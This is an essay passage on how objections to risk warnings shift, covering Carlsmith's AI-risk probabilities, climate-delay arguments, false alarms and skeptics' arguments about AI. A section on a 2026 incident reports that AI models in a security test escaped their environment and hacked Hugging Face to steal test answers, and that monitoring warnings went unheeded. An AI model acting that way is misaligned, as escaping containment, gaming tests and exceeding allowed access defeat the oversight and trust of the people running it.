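| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
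| Overall estimate | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1 percent. Someone who accepts them all and then becomes certain of the first premise, about capability, should divide by 0.65, which gives 7.9 percent. How much a skeptic should update depends on which premise she doubted. If she gave the capability premise only 20 percent but agreed with Carlsmith about the rest, her total would be 1.6 percent. Once systems with that capability arrive, it should rise fivefold, to 7.9 percent.

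Suppose another skeptic always thought capable AI was 90 percent likely but gave only 5 percent to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build. With the other premises included, he put the whole argument at 0.9 percent. Becoming certain about capable AI should raise that only to 1 percent, and he can truthfully say he never doubted that premise.

If the first skeptic still says 1.6 percent after conceding capability, she must have cut the combined probability of the other five premises to a fifth of what it was. If she spread the cut evenly, she lowered each one by more than a quarter, so that 80 percent became 58 and 40 became 29. She may have good reasons, but she should be able to name them. For example, the new systems might have turned out easier to control than she expected, which would be evidence about the third premise.

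Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Even certainty that AI will become capable enough would have raised it only to 7.9 percent, so he must also have become more worried about something else.

The numbers are rough. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. By that standard, the difference between 5.1 and 7.9 percent is too small to notice, and a skeptic's failure to adjust for it is no reason to accuse her of bad faith. A failure to move from 1.6 to 7.9 percent is a better reason for suspicion, at least if she had stated the original figures.

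The superforecasters thought each of the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and each of the last three much less likely. If they had given only the last three answers, in the middle of a public argument, they would have sounded as if they had lost the debate about capability and retreated to saying that the damage would be limited. But they gave all six estimates together, so their doubts about the later premises were not a response to losing on the earlier ones.

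The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of their own overall estimate, which illustrates how unreliable such chains can be. Long chains may push estimates down because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, and ten premises at 90 percent each give only 35 percent. People may also fail to imagine properly a world in which the earlier premises are true, and the catastrophe could happen in ways that the premises leave out. Carlsmith acknowledged all of this and treated his total as a lower bound, but replied that an argument with fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

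The forecaster Eli Lifland objected in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's framing biases people toward low numbers. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, while Lifland preferred to ask what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If safety also takes several steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of success, multiplying those chances gives a high probability of failure. A long list of doubts can therefore lower or raise the estimated risk, depending on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to safety.

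Carlsmith took this arithmetic further in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), after noticing that many people became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out. That makes sense if the progress surprised them, but if they expected it, they should already have been that worried. A person's estimate today has to be the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The skeptic who gave capability 20 percent was therefore implicitly saying that her estimate would be 7.9 percent if the systems arrived.

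This suggests testing for retreat by asking doubters beforehand what they will believe if the premise they dispute turns out to be true, which is fairer than judging their statements afterward. The superforecasters answered a question of this kind. They gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks) would arrive by 2070. They gave a 6 percent chance that, if it did, it would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The later date accounts for part of the difference between that 6 percent and their 1 percent for 2070, but anyone who shared their view should become more worried if such a system arrives.

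### Who may call an argument delay

Few people in public debates state probabilities, so critics usually judge them by the kind of argument they make. Pflieger and De Pryck (2023) objected to this in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, a reply to the list of 12 delay arguments. They wrote that the same sentence can serve opposite purposes. An oil-producing country may praise new technology as an excuse to keep investing in fossil fuels, while another country may do so because it is decarbonizing. A warning that a policy will hurt poor households may be meant to block the policy or to improve it.

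Their greater worry was that if the label "delay" covers any criticism that mentions justice, innovation or cost, people can dismiss the criticism without answering it. They also noticed that many of the list's examples came from rich countries, and from right-leaning politicians and companies with an interest in the outcome. They thought this undercut the claim that all kinds of speakers make such arguments.

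William Lamb, the lead author of the original list, accepted much of this. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, reviewed studies of climate arguments published up to March 2024 and found that few discussed intent openly. They defined intent as purposely spreading misinformation, which they thought observers could judge from actions and affiliations. Motive, the private reason for acting, they considered unobservable. From the review they drew three things to examine, and they added three of their own:

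- **Interests:** whether climate policy would cost the speaker money, or whether the speaker has ties to a group it would cost.
- **Behavior:** whether votes, investments or private statements fit the public ones.
- **Track record:** whether the speaker has repeatedly made contrarian claims before.
- **Density:** whether the speaker makes many claims in quick succession, so that nobody can answer them all.
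- **Ambiguity:** whether the speaker leaves it unclear that ambitious action is necessary.
- **Professional setting:** whether the speaker is a politician, publicist or commentator who has the means to know how the message will land.

They wrote that one positive answer leaves room for doubt and that several together should reduce it. They called such judgments subjective and said nobody should use the idea of delay to stifle discussion of how policies affect people.

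Behavior is the strongest of the six because it can expose a difference between what people believe and what they say, as it did in the tobacco files. It can also count in someone's favor. In 1986 DuPont would have done badly on interests, track record and professional setting, yet it was about to support the treaty.

The other tests have problems that Lamb and Mattila didn't fully address. The density test counts against anyone who sincerely doubts all five premises, and none of the studies they reviewed had measured density. The ambiguity test is worse, because someone who honestly thinks modest measures are enough can't affirm that ambitious action is necessary. Their disagreement then counts as a sign of deceit, as Pflieger and De Pryck feared. Lamb and Mattila partly concede this, since they said that the study of intent presupposes that the speaker is spreading misinformation. Whether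 the claims are misleading has to be settled first, by checking the facts and the logic.

A more basic problem with track record is that a person who denied warming in 2005, accepted it in 2015 and now complains about costs has the same record whether the evidence persuaded him or he merely found a better excuse. Counting his old position against him penalizes people for changing their minds. How heavily it should count depends on how many former deniers were persuaded, and there is almost no research on that. Only one study in the review, Ekberg and Pressfeldt's study of three Swedes, followed named individuals or organizations to see whether they moved from denial to delay. At least one of the three had moved from delay to denial.

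## Warnings that proved false

Historians keep returning to leaded gasoline, tobacco, ozone and climate change because the warnings about them were right. Studying only such disputes can show that opponents of true warnings change their objections, but not that an opponent who does so is probably wrong. That would also require looking at how often opponents of false warnings change theirs. Similarly, a doctor who learned that nine in ten of her lung cancer patients drank coffee couldn't tell whether coffee was linked to the disease without also asking people who didn't have it.

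False warnings are likely to meet the same objections as true ones. Suppose activists wrongly accuse a company of poisoning people. The company will say that nobody has shown any harm, that the people who are ill have other causes for their illness, and that a ban would be expensive. If a flawed study then seems to confirm the harm, the company may talk more about the expense. Its critics will see this as a retreat, although its first answer was correct.

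### What the sequence is worth as evidence

Suppose someone gives a contested warning a 30 percent chance of being true, and opponents go through the familiar sequence of objections in 90 percent of disputes over true warnings and 70 percent of disputes over false ones. Out of 1,000 such warnings, 300 would be true and 700 false. The sequence would appear in 270 of the true cases and 490 of the false ones, so the warning would be true in 270 of the 760 disputes where it appeared, or about 36 percent. Watching opponents go through the sequence should therefore raise the person's belief in the warning by only about six points.

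The result depends mostly on how often the sequence appears when the warning is false. The table keeps the other two figures the same.

| Share of false warnings that meet the sequence | Chance the warning is true if the sequence appears | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 36% | 13% |
| 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 10% | 79% | 5% |

People who treat a retreat as proof are assuming something like the last row. The percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The tobacco companies kept to a single objection about lung cancer for over forty years, and according to the last column, in every row but the first, that consistency would have been evidence against a warning that was true.

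### Counting true and false warnings

The starting figure of 30 percent should come from a sample of warnings that somebody collected without knowing how they would turn out. The best attempt is a 2004 book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University on health warnings from 1948 to 1971. He took his cases from Edward Lawless, whose team had listed more than 200 episodes in which news about a technology alarmed the public and had picked 45 for close study. Lawless published in 1977, before anyone could know the outcome of many of the disputes. Mazur judged 31 of the cases with about 30 years of further evidence and found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in Resources.

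That is a success rate of 58 percent. With only 31 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent even if Lawless had chosen them at random, which he didn't. Using the figures in the second row of the table, someone who started at 58 percent would move to 64 percent after seeing the sequence.

Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished the true warnings from the false ones. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognized institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if no other health scares were in the news at the time. The amount of hype made no difference. According to the review, Rachel Carson's warning about DDT would have done badly on the first two signs, since she wrote as a journalist and citizen for an audience that remembered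 recent scares.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They took most of the cases from a few books and checked each one against scientific reviews by international bodies, national agencies or, failing those, journals. A case counted as false only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the risk did not exist.

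Only four cases proved to be false alarms: the 1976 American campaign against swine flu, the cancer label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than feared. Of the rest, 28 were real risks, 32 were still undecided, and in 11 regulators had never acted. In seven the critics had considered only part of the risk, and in six the remedy carried risks of its own. The real risks that critics had listed as false alarms included ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

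The total of four depends heavily on the definition. It excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because regulators never acted on it, though large studies found no link and most people would call it a false alarm. If all 11 alarms of this kind and all 32 undecided cases were false, the total would reach its upper limit of 47 of 88, or 53 percent instead of 5. Undecided cases may stay undecided for a long time, because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had at that time classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

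The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, agreed that testing how often precaution is misplaced was an excellent idea, but argued that the team had labeled risks "real" on weak grounds. For example, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and disputed statistical associations as known causes. He wrote that such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as real.

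Two members of the team presented the results again in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a series of case studies on hazards. Its first volume (2001) contained only warnings that governments had wrongly ignored. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, concluded that fear of false alarms "is misplaced" because they are so few. Their sample can't support that conclusion because it contains only alleged false alarms, which can show how often the critics were wrong. Estimating how often warnings are wrong requires a list of warnings, like Lawless's.

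The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached the opposite verdict after studying many of the same disputes with his students at Berkeley. According to one reviewer, his book *But Is It True?* found that claims of imminent catastrophe other than ozone depletion were "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". Wildavsky ended by rejecting the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious risk before the evidence is conclusive.

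| Study | Which warnings | What counts against a warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur | 31 public alarms, 1948–1971 | Later evidence shows no real threat to health | 13 of 31 false |
| Hansen and colleagues | 88 that critics had called false | Regulators acted, and there is high confidence that the risk did not exist | 4 of 88 false |
| Wildavsky | Well-known environmental and safety disputes | The claim is false, unproven or negligible | Most fail |

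Much of the disagreement is about whether an unproven risk counts as a false alarm. Wildavsky says it does, while Hansen and his colleagues say it does not. The cranberry scare of 1959, over a weedkiller that might cause cancer, is a false alarm in the review of Mazur's book, but Hansen and his colleagues consider it undecided. Wildavsky's rule risks closing cases too early. In 1995 he held that acid rain did little or no harm to American forests and lakes, but a year later a federal assessment found that it had damaged sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern states. Both sides decide doubtful cases in advance by choosing where the burden of proof falls, as Robert Kehoe did for leaded gasoline.

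### Power lines and swine flu

Two alarms show whether skeptics of a weak warning argue differently from opponents of a sound one. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported a link between childhood cancer in Denver and the magnetic fields from nearby power lines. In 1987 a television report on another Denver study said that children in homes with stronger fields were twice as likely to develop cancer. Three years later the writer Paul Brodeur told viewers that the fields were "extremely hazardous to human health" (both clips appear in a documentary by Retro Report). A Houston jury had already awarded damages to a school district in 1985, and the utility later moved a line at a cost of more than $8 million, according to Holmes Report's *Power Lines* (1994).

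The second alarm began in January 1976, when a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, and on March 24 President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

| Alarm | Date | What skeptics argued | Closest kind of objection |
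|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | January 1995 | Brodeur succeeds because "fear sells" | None (attack on the messenger) |
| | April 1995 | Nobody has shown a consistent causal link | Attribution |
| | April 1995 | The cost is out of proportion to "the risk, if any" | Severity and feasibility |
| | 1997 | The currents that the fields induce are about 1,000 times weaker than the body's own | Attribution |
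| | 1998 | New studies have still found no effect | Attribution |
| Swine flu | March 1976 | Make the vaccine, but store it until there is a clearer sign of a pandemic | Urgency |
| | 1976 | Officials are being alarmist, and the manufacturers will profit | Severity, and an attack on motives |
| | 1976 | The virus caused only mild illness in volunteers and monkeys | Severity |
| | December 1976 | The vaccine itself may be causing a nerve disease | Feasibility |

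The first power line entry comes from Reason (1995), the 1997 argument from a National Academy of Sciences panel reported in Physics and Society (1997), and the others from the American Physical Society (1995) and its later restatement. The society's council cited the lack of evidence, the excessive cost and the neglect of more serious problems in one short statement, which it reaffirmed in 2005. Ethyl and DuPont had argued in the alternative in the same way in 1973. The physicists also kept their attribution objection, as the tobacco companies had, but they had a much better case.

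The cases of smoking and magnetic fields differ partly in the size of the effect. A hidden trait would need 17.5-fold links to both smoking and cancer to explain smokers' ninefold risk, but 2.2-fold links to both magnetic fields and leukemia would be enough to explain the 1.44-fold risk of leukemia in more recent pooled studies. The order of the objections would not have shown this difference.

In the swine flu dispute, the skeptics raised their objections in nearly the reverse of the claimed order. They first disputed the urgency and ended with evidence that there was no epidemic. About 40 million Americans had been vaccinated when the government suspended the program in December, after doctors reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, six fatal. The rate of the syndrome was one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among unvaccinated people. Swine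 flu did not appear anywhere that winter.

The decision to act on the alarm may have been reasonable even though the alarm was false. The 1957 pandemic had cost the country about $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of a similar loss, a 4 percent chance of a pandemic was enough to justify spending $135 million. This calculation leaves out the risk of the vaccine. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine because of that risk, but the advisory committee never properly discussed his suggestion.

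### Warners fall back too

The power line warning also grew weaker. Brodeur had warned of a grave hazard to the general public. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the fields as only "possibly" carcinogenic, mainly because of childhood leukemia at unusually high exposures. According to *Risk Factors for Childhood Leukemia*, the combined estimate from all studies was about twice the normal risk in the mid-1990s and had fallen to 1.44 times by 2017, though the decline was not statistically significant. British researchers found that an excess of leukemia among children born near high-voltage lines had faded away since the 1970s (*Childhood cancer research in Oxford II*).

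Seomun, Lee and Park (2021), in *Exposure to extremely low-frequency magnetic fields and childhood cancer*, combined 30 studies and found the odds of childhood leukemia 1.72 times as high at exposures of 0.4 microtesla, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.35. But no one has found a mechanism, and experiments on cells and animals haven't confirmed the effect. The alarm of 1990 was greatly exaggerated, at the least, though a small risk may yet prove real.

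These warnings softened mostly because scientists followed the evidence, and the boldest claim had come from a journalist, though a hostile observer could describe the change as a retreat from "extremely hazardous" to "possibly carcinogenic" to "we can't rule it out". Skeptics who concede a point deserve the same allowance, since they may also be doing so because the evidence changed.

Defenders of precaution also have a fallback argument. Hansen and Tickner wrote that a false alarm may still be worthwhile if it leads to innovation, and they credited the swine flu program with better knowledge of vaccines and a national disease surveillance system. Those benefits were real, but they were not the reason anyone proposed vaccinating 200 million people.

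### How a false alarm spreads

Some false warnings seem plausible enough to last and provoke a series of objections. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explained how this happens in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each person who repeats a warning makes it easier to recall, so it seems more plausible to the next person, who repeats it in turn. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade.

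In an informational cascade, people who know little adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. Suppose a product is harmless, but each person has a private hint about it that has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, and they announce their opinions one by one. There is a 16 percent chance that the first two hints both point to danger. If they do, the first two people say "danger," and the third sensibly agrees even if her own hint points to safety, because it is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so they all wrongly say "danger" and their hints never become public.

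In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned about Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. It estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The television program *60 Minutes* showed an apple with a skull and crossbones, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. No official wanted to seem careless about children's health. This was a reputational cascade, in which people say what they think will win approval.

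The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk from Alar at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the group's figure. By then shops and schools had removed apples, and growers in Washington State had lost at least $125 million. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market that year. Some scientists still defend the original warning as sound.

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, a neighborhood beside a chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. In 1980 someone leaked an unreviewed study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and The New York Times put it on the front page. Residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 families. Reviewers later discredited the study, and follow-up work found no unusual pattern of illness. Yet Hansen and his colleagues classify Love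 Canal as a real risk.

Kuran and Sunstein said they chose examples that "nicely illustrate" their theory, so these cases can't show how often alarms spread this way. The famous true warnings similarly can't show how often opponents retreat. Kuran and Sunstein also recognized that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Companies can start cascades too, for example by publicizing a few enormous damage awards to build support for limits on lawsuits.

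A cascade can therefore spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg (2026) made this point in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* about Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Coxon's larger audience is not evidence that his warning was better founded than Leike's.

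## How objections to AI risk have changed

Cigarettes and CFCs were already on sale when scientists began to warn about them, and leaded gasoline went on sale the year after the first warning. The most serious warnings about AI concern systems more capable than any companies have released, so the dispute is largely about a forecast.

The five objections therefore take slightly different forms for AI. The existence objection is that capable AI won't arrive, or that present systems can do much less than they seem to. The attribution objection is that capable AI will come, but any harm will be the fault of the people who use it. The severity objection is that the harm will resemble that of earlier technologies. The feasibility objection is that nobody can slow AI down or make it safe, or that trying would cost too much. The urgency objection is that the danger is too distant to work on now.

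### Objections from 2014 to 2026

The table gives the dates of some well-known statements, but it is only a selection, so it can't show how common each objection was. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes Brooks and Littman. O'Shaughnessy wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in 2023, and IBM's *AI superintelligence* quotes Smolinski, an IBM vice president. The last entry is from Bryson's blog post *AI will not "launch" again* (2026). LeCun and Zador wrote in *Scientific American*, Marcus in the magazine *Nautilus*, and Andreessen in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Vance was talking to a New York Times columnist.

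| Date | Speaker | What the speaker claimed | Closest kind of objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Recent advances are a long way from a machine with a will of its own | Urgency |
| March 2015 | Andrew Ng, AI researcher | Worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Urgency |
| 2015 | Michael Littman, computer scientist | Studying the safety of general AI before anyone understands general AI is futile | Feasibility and urgency |
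| 2019 | Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, AI researcher and neuroscientist | Intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate | Attribution |
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Existence |
| April 2023 | Andrew Ng | There is no realistic way to carry out a pause | Feasibility |
| June 2023 | Marc Andreessen, investor | AI can't want to kill anyone, and the greatest risk is that China wins | Attribution and feasibility |
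| September 2023 | Matt O'Shaughnessy, policy researcher | The risks are more evolutionary than revolutionary | Severity |
| Late 2024 | Brent Smolinski, IBM | Talk of imminent superintelligence is "totally exaggerated" | Existence |
| April 2025 | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | AI will change society over decades, as electricity did | Severity and urgency |
| May 2025 | JD Vance, U.S. vice president | If the United States pauses, China may not | Feasibility |
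| September 2026 | Joanna Bryson, AI researcher | AI will not "launch" in the next six months, and other crises are already under way | Existence and urgency |

According to the sequence claim, people should object first that a risk doesn't exist and last that it isn't urgent. With AI, the urgency objections came first. When superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) looked remote, a skeptic could accept nearly all of the argument for AI risk and reply that the problem wasn't urgent yet. Doubts about whether the technology worked at all became more prominent once companies were saying that superintelligence was close.

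The existence objection is older than the table suggests, though. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), an earlier survey by a University of Louisville computer scientist, cites a 2009 panel of the main American AI society. Its members were skeptical that machines would ever design smarter and smarter successors, or that there would be a large-scale loss of control.

Ng allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future, but he saw no more reason to work on them than on overcrowding on Mars, which nobody had reached. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply that companies are spending heavily on more capable AI, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. On that view, a closer analogy would be planning the move without considering what people would breathe.

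Ng's objection was reasonable if the danger was remote and people would have enough warning to prepare. The chemical industry made a similar assumption when it expected its ozone stations to give early warning. Yampolskiy replied that safety methods might take longer to develop than the dangerous systems, in which case there would be no time to spare.

### What skeptics were already saying in 2021

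Yampolskiy's 2021 survey listed 35 objections to AI risk. He grouped them by subject, but they also cover all five kinds.

| Kind of objection | Examples from the 2021 list |
|---|---|
| Existence | AI doesn't exist; superintelligence is impossible; self-improvement is impossible |
| Attribution | AI can be just a tool; malevolent AI is no worse than malevolent people |
| Severity | Superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic; it would be benevolent |
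| Feasibility | AI can't be safe; safety work can't be done today; it only slows research down |
| Urgency | Superintelligence is too far off; progress will be gradual enough to leave time to prepare |

All of these objections were in circulation more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and some were much older. Yampolskiy drew on a list that Alan Turing published in 1950. It included what Turing called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would have such dreadful consequences that we should hope they never exist.

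The survey also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sorted objections into denials that the problem is real, deflections that accept the problem but advise against trying to solve it, and instant solutions such as putting the AI in a box. Russell described them as thought bubbles that appear over a technical audience's heads when they first hear about the problem. That fits the repertoire view, since he describes the objections as coming to mind almost together.

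Neither survey dates the objections or shows how much weight people gave them, and both argue for a position. The 2023 survey sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of "mistaken thinking" behind them, which assumes they are mistaken. The 2021 list includes, under bias, the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, though a poll could test that claim.

No one seems to have systematically counted objections to AI risk over time, as Coan and his colleagues did for climate change, so we can't say which objection was the most common in any year. Commentators have offered impressions instead. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) argued in March that people had moved on from extinction risk after the alarm of 2023. That may be right, but people could be talking about it less because they stopped believing in it, got used to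 it, or started arguing about jobs. Someone could measure the changes by training a classifier on Yampolskiy's 35 headings and running it over newspapers and congressional speeches.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed skeptical position is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 while both were at Princeton. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They meant the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI. They rejected the view, common to utopians and pessimists, that AI is something like a separate species.

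Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. A laboratory may produce a better model in months. Companies then have to build products on it, and hospitals, banks and factories have to test those products, retrain staff, reorganize work and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric power. They therefore expected AI's effects on the economy and society to take decades as well, even if the models kept improving.

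They also distinguished intelligence from power. A very capable system can still have little power if people limit what it can reach, monitor and audit it, and keep the ability to shut it down. They saw control as a wide set of ordinary engineering and institutional tools, and considered catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals the most speculative of the risks they discussed. They preferred policies that make society more resilient over policies that keep AI in a few hands, which they thought would concentrate power and make the whole system more fragile.

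This combines severity and urgency objections with a feasibility objection to one kind of remedy. It isn't a case for doing nothing, though Lamb and Mattila's ambiguity test would count against it.

The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the claim that slow adoption protects against harm. Slow adoption limits harms that require many people to adopt AI, such as mass unemployment, but it gives much less protection against a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened in July 2026. Their emphasis on ordinary controls is better supported, because OpenAI's own monitoring produced a warning that the company didn't act on.

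### A pause that nobody can enforce, or that China would win

None of the 35 headings in the 2021 survey mentions a pause or China. In March 2023 an open letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and objections to a pause soon followed. People argue against a remedy mainly when somebody proposes it, as think tanks did with the Waxman-Markey climate bill in 2009.

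Ng made the futility argument within days of the letter. He saw no realistic way to stop every team from building larger models unless governments stepped in, and he thought it would be terrible policy for governments to pause a technology they didn't understand. The first point implies that a pause would prevent less of the harm, and the second that it would have greater downsides.

The argument about China also makes a pause in AI development look more harmful. Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk, but when a columnist asked Vance whether the United States could pause, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. This resembles the "free rider" excuse among the 12 climate delay arguments, and both have some truth to them. A country that stops alone may fall behind without making anybody safer.

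The objection that other countries would keep developing AI only counts against one country stopping alone. The CFC industry raised the same objection to American controls in 1986, and the Montreal Protocol addressed it by restricting foreign producers too. Whether governments could check compliance with an AI agreement is a separate question, and a harder one than it was for chemical plants.

The two sides also have different dangers in mind. Building powerful AI first helps if the main risk is that a rival government will use it, but not if the main risk is that the builders lose control of it, because whoever builds it first would also be the first to face that problem.

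### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on July 21. In August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which stated that the models had been running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

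Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that experts called the attack a wake-up call. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the columnist Casey Newton described three kinds of dismissal he had received on the social network Bluesky: that the attack was a marketing stunt, that the models had no real intent, and that they were only echoing their training data. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

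The first dismissal is closest to an existence objection, because it denies that the event happened as described. It had some basis at first. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, cited the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had presented its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release and then attracted a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. When Wilkins wrote on July 27, the public had little evidence beyond statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face, although Hugging Face's chief executive had confirmed the attack.

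A month later the suspicion was much harder to sustain. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't learned of the breach until a week after it happened, and that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to the week from July 7 to July 13, so it wasn't a full outside investigation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and staff decided the test didn't need to stop. A company staging a show of strength would be very unlikely to invent such embarrassing details. Thickstun's point that OpenAI benefits from sounding dangerous could still be true of its publicity.

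The other two dismissals look like attribution objections. One Bluesky user told Newton that "the only intent comes from the prompt", meaning the instruction a person gives the model. Another blamed hacker stories and science fiction in the training data.

In the earlier disputes, however, people who disputed the attribution pointed to another cause, such as Fisher's hidden trait or volcanic chlorine, that would have produced the harm without the product. Neither explanation on Bluesky involves such a cause. The break-in would not have happened without the models, whether the idea came from the instruction, old hacker stories or somewhere else. The training data is part of how the product works, much as tar is part of how cigarettes cause cancer.

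These are better understood as objections to the narrower claim that AI systems have aims of their own. People can reject that claim and still accept that the systems are dangerous, as they do with computer viruses. Intent still matters, though, because if it had come from the instructions, careful instructions would be an adequate remedy. OpenAI's account is evidence that it didn't, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

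The argument about intent was also three years old. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that expecting AI to decide to kill people was a "category error", because AI isn't alive. The Bluesky user who said the intent was in the prompt used the same phrase.

Blaming an AI company for the harm its agents cause can be an argument for regulating it. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) wrote that "so-called rogue agents" do what people program them to do, but he didn't treat this as a reason for inaction. He blamed OpenAI, wanted its management replaced, and thought the board should be liable if it did nothing. He was discussing a New York Times report that executives had ignored two employees who warned about poor monitoring months earlier. Four days before that article, in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, Marcus (2026) had stressed that the attacks went well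 beyond Hugging Face.

Technology companies mostly didn't dispute the incident but argued about the remedy. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that within a week of the announcement, many of them, led by Nvidia, had signed a letter urging the U.S. government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This was a feasibility objection, supported by a real example. According to Platformer, Hugging Face had relied on Chinese open models to defend itself because restrictions on the leading American ones made them unusable for this. In the letter, the companies also conceded that developers lose control of a model once they release it.

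### The word "denialism"

Yampolskiy first used the term "AI risk denier" in a paper in 2015. His 2021 definition, adapted from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial, covers denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He applied the term fully only to people who deny risks from existing systems. For risks from future superintelligence, he thought "skepticism" was fairer, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system.

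Later writers dropped that distinction. Newton called people who dismissed the Hugging Face attack "AI denialists" and compared them to climate deniers who think scientists are in it for the money. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, described three forms of denialism: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot" repeating patterns in text, and that its economic effects will be small. He ranked them, starting with the purest denial, but didn't claim that people move from one to the next. All three are about how capable or important AI is, and someone could hold any of them while wanting strict regulation.

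In late 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had received mixed reviews, the AI researcher Louis Rosenberg responded in VentureBeat to claims that progress had "hit the wall." He called these claims denial, in the sense of the first stage of grief, and described them as a defense against the prospect of machines outthinking people.

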